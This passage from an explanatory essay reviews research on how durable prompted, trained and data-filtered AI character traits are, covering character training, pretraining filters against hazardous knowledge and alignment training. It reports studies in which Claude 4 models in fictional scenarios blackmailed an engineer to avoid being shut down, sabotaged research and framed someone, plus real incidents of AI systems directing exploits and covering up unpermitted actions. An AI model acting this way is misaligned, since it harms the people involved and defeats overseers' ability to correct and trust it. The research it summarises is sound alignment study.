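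Researchers could train a model with a 2010 cutoff on web text, which is far more plentiful than surviving text from before 1931 and needs no scanning. The training data would be in modern English, so the usual questions and judges would work. It would also cover security flaws, so researchers could fine-tune the model on much the same insecure code used for GPT-4o. They would not have to invent a 1930 equivalent and judge whether it was equally bad.

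However, a model with a 2010 cutoff would have read about HAL and the Terminator, and about the early arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous. It would lack only later material, such as descriptions of ChatGPT and its successors, the millions of transcripts they produced, and the commentary on them. The cutoff would therefore test whether a model needs to have read about these chatbots. To test the effect of the older stories as well, the builders could train a second model with the same cutoff and filter out fiction and essays about AI. The two models would share nearly all their text, so a difference between them would be much easier to interpret than one between Talkie and its twin.

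They would still have to check the dates, because web pages change after publication. A blog post from 2009 may have comments from 2023 underneath it. TypewriterLM had a similar problem with misdated journals.

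## How durable prompts, character training and data filtering are

A developer can ask for a character in a prompt, train it into a finished model, or leave certain text out of the pretraining data. The results may look alike at first, but they differ when someone tries to undo the change or gives the model a task its training did not cover.

"Robust" has three meanings in this work, and a trait can be robust in one sense and fragile in another. It may resist instructions, so that a sarcastic model stays sarcastic when the user tells it to stop. It may survive further training on other text. Or it may hold in unfamiliar situations, as when a model that behaves well in conversation also behaves well while handling a company's email. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested resistance to instructions, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested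 resistance to further training, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked mostly at unfamiliar situations. Persona drift is a separate problem, because it happens when nobody is trying to change the model.

### Telling a model to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues wanted to know whether training can give a model a character that is more than a role. They used three small chat models and wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. The constitution for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Others describe a remorseful assistant, a poetic one, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

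They began with distillation. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, answered a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without it. Direct preference optimization, a method of training on pairs of answers, then made the small model favour the answer in character, *y*⁺, over its own plain answer, *y*⁻. The core of the method is to minimize

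−log σ(β · [log(P(*y*⁺)/P₀(*y*⁺)) − log(P(*y*⁻)/P₀(*y*⁻))]),

where P₀ is the model before training, P is the model as it trains, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and β was 0.1. At the start P equals P₀, the bracket is zero, and the loss is 0.69. If the bracket reaches 20, the loss falls to 0.13. That could mean that *y*⁺ has become 22,000 times more probable and *y*⁻ 22,000 times less, which sounds drastic. Over an answer of 200 tokens, though, it takes a change of only about 5% in the average token's probability. The training examples left out the constitution, so the small model learned to answer in character with nothing in the prompt asking for it.

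The distilled model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as letters and biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues trained it on this text, a stage they call introspection, to fill in details of the character that the constitution had left out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

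To measure how training changed the models' preferences, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits and not to say which, and a judge model inferred the choice from its answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. The models also chose opposing traits such as arrogance less often, although the constitutions describe only what the character should be like. This would be expected if training selects a whole character, as the simulator account holds.

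The main test gave each model 500 new questions with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Models given a character through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, preserved the characters much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most durable on average, and training with both distillation and introspection worked better than distillation alone.

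In another test, the original model answered the first question in its usual manner. The trained model then took over, and the user said "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score for the second answer. F1 combines how often the classifier's label was right with how many of each character's answers it found, and is at most 1. The table also shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers to ordinary questions more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

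| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1, with introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

On the mixture account, a first answer in the assistant's voice is evidence that the assistant is speaking, so it should make the next answer more likely to be in that voice too. Introspection made the characters much better at resisting this effect. The coherence scores are less trustworthy because GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge. Gemma's near tie with prompting also suggests that some models can play a character quite well from a prompt, as long as nobody interrupts.

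The eight instructions test different things. One asks for an answer "that feels most like you". If a model trained to be sarcastic stays sarcastic, it has complied and given some evidence of what it treats as its normal self. Another asks for the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", and a model that stays sarcastic after that has disobeyed. When a prompted model is told to ignore earlier instructions about style and drops the character, it is following the instruction. Averaging over the eight therefore mixes depth of character with failure to follow instructions, and separate scores would be more informative.

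*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that persona prompts have much less effect on models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, than on models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. The same training also makes models worse at expressing a persona when someone wants one. A historian who wants a convincing Londoner of 1913 might therefore do best with a model that a safety team would consider too easily changed by prompts. The paper proposes a training method meant to resist harmful personas while preserving useful ones.

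*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested harmful personas on Gemma-2-27B, including two *Game of Thrones* schemers, Varys and Cersei, who were kept out of training. Across 205 scenarios, versions of the model with moral training resisted the personas far better than the original. A control model that was exposed to bad personas just as often during training, but received random rewards, gained no comparable resistance, so exposure alone was not enough. The version trained against personas learned mainly from a reward for its reasoning. Rewarding good actions taught it little because Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds.

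### Training a model again

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to release models whose weights anyone could download, without releasing a certain kind of hazardous scientific knowledge. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, so it is not enough for the model to resist instructions.

They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the last stage, the milder filter used a trained classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. For comparison, they trained a matched model on unfiltered data.

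The alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which takes a finished model that has the hazardous knowledge and trains it so that text on the subject produces activations at right angles to its original ones. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of that text. Before any tampering, the two methods limited hazardous knowledge about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the model had to assign a probability to each answer separately, a test on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Neither method harmed general ability much.

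Such tests are easy to design badly. On the original four-option quiz, always picking the longest answer gave the right one 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Since those articles did not teach the hazardous subject, the circuit-broken model must already have had the knowledge in its weights.

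This is the best evidence in any of the cases for the basic claim behind vintage models, that leaving text out has an effect that suppressing knowledge cannot. It also supports Underwood and colleagues' doubts about unlearning the twentieth century. The models are resistant because anyone who wants the knowledge back has to teach it, and 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of their original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can run more. They expect good text on the subject to be harder to obtain than computing time. Their models also had no chat training, so the experiment can't show whether post-training would restore any of the knowledge.

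A more serious limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use facts in its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the use of supplied text as well as recall. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several other attacks better than either did alone. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

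A vintage model has the same weakness, because restricting its training data doesn't stop it from learning later facts from a user's questions. Asking Talkie for its opinion of the Second World War, for example, reveals that the war happened. After twenty such questions, Talkie could infer a fair outline of the century, and its answers would no longer be those of a speaker from 1930. Interviewers could reduce the problem by starting a new conversation for each question and keeping later facts out of the wording.

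### From knowledge to character

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for what they call propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or to go along with harmful requests. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pretraining data and then gave the models safety training, but these models were sometimes easier to attack than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues examined some of the filtered models and found no consistent advantage under fine-tuning either.

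O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects technical facts and propensities differently because models learn them differently. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. A propensity needs no precise knowledge. A model can learn what cruelty looks like from almost any novel, and removing every example would leave very little training text. The other groups had proposed that a model needs some acquaintance with bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may be true of propensities but not of facts.

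They call this speculation, but the emergent misalignment in Talkie fits it well. Talkie's filters kept out most facts from after 1930 but did not remove the wickedness in earlier text. So a data restriction is good evidence about what a model can know, but much weaker evidence about how it will behave.

Changing a model's character also looks far easier than filling a gap in its knowledge. A list of 208 bird names was enough to make GPT-4.1 act as if it were in another century, while 305 million tokens did not teach the filtered models the subject they were missing. The comparison is loose, because the models differed and only the bird-name experiment drew on something the model had already learned. That second difference probably explains the result, since GPT-4.1 had already learned many other characters and the filtered models had no hidden knowledge of the subject to recover.

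Maiya and colleagues did not fine-tune their character-trained models further, so we don't know whether a "loving" Llama would stay loving after training on Wikipedia articles. If it reverted to the ordinary assistant, as the circuit-broken models recovered their knowledge, that would suggest that character training, like circuit breaking, covers what was there before without removing it.

### Outside the situations in the training data

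Kutasov and colleagues worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model acting on its own sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model read a company's email, learned that the man about to wipe it was having an affair, and threatened to expose him.

Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that in a situation so unlike this training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and continued it. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. A prompted persona also removes the name, so a Claude model playing a clerk of 1913 may lose some of the effect of its training.

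The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
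| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of an AI declining to do wrong had little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. Conversations in which the model advised a user who faced a dilemma matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of behaviour than models trained on scenarios like the test. The audit result matters more because training on near copies of a test can lower the score without changing much other behaviour, which makes the test less useful for detecting problems.

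The advice worked because Claude had revised every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, not because of the choice of subject. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this last revision, the rate went back up to 19%, so training on mediocre advice was hardly better than no extra training.

These experiments also count against a strict reading of Yudkowsky's claim that the talker does not control the doer. Training the models only to give advice changed what they did when they had tools and a motive. But the models wrote out their reasons before acting, which may have made what they said influence what they did more than usual.

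### Whether documents about good behaviour last

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. A large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which statement of principles their earlier training documents described.

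OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a less encouraging result, using the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had written. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

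On questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues found. On most tests of ordinary chat, the two copies trained on text about AI scored about the same as each other, and no worse than the copy that was not. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the three averages did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the copy trained on text about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on text about good AIs. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that training on any text about the subject may make such failures more salient to a model and so help it learn from later training.

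Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, report that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Training that rewards correct answers is the harder test of whether the benefits last. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described a particular character and its reasons, while OpenAI's showed various AIs making one choice or the other. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to train models on each set of documents and then apply each kind of later training to them.

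Training on behaviour can also carry over without such documents. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI study that had used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. On one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the traits improved in subjects left out of the training, and the model also resisted harmful persona prompts better. This one experiment therefore covers two of the three senses of robustness. Results on other models were much weaker, which they attributed mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

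In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, which had published the hopeful results in May. His assessment is compatible with those results, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious training hardly generalized, and they had developed their better methods against a handful of fictional tests. Lindsey was writing after real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had directed exploits at real people and computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Tests about blackmail and framing colleagues may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in the kind of work where those incidents happened.
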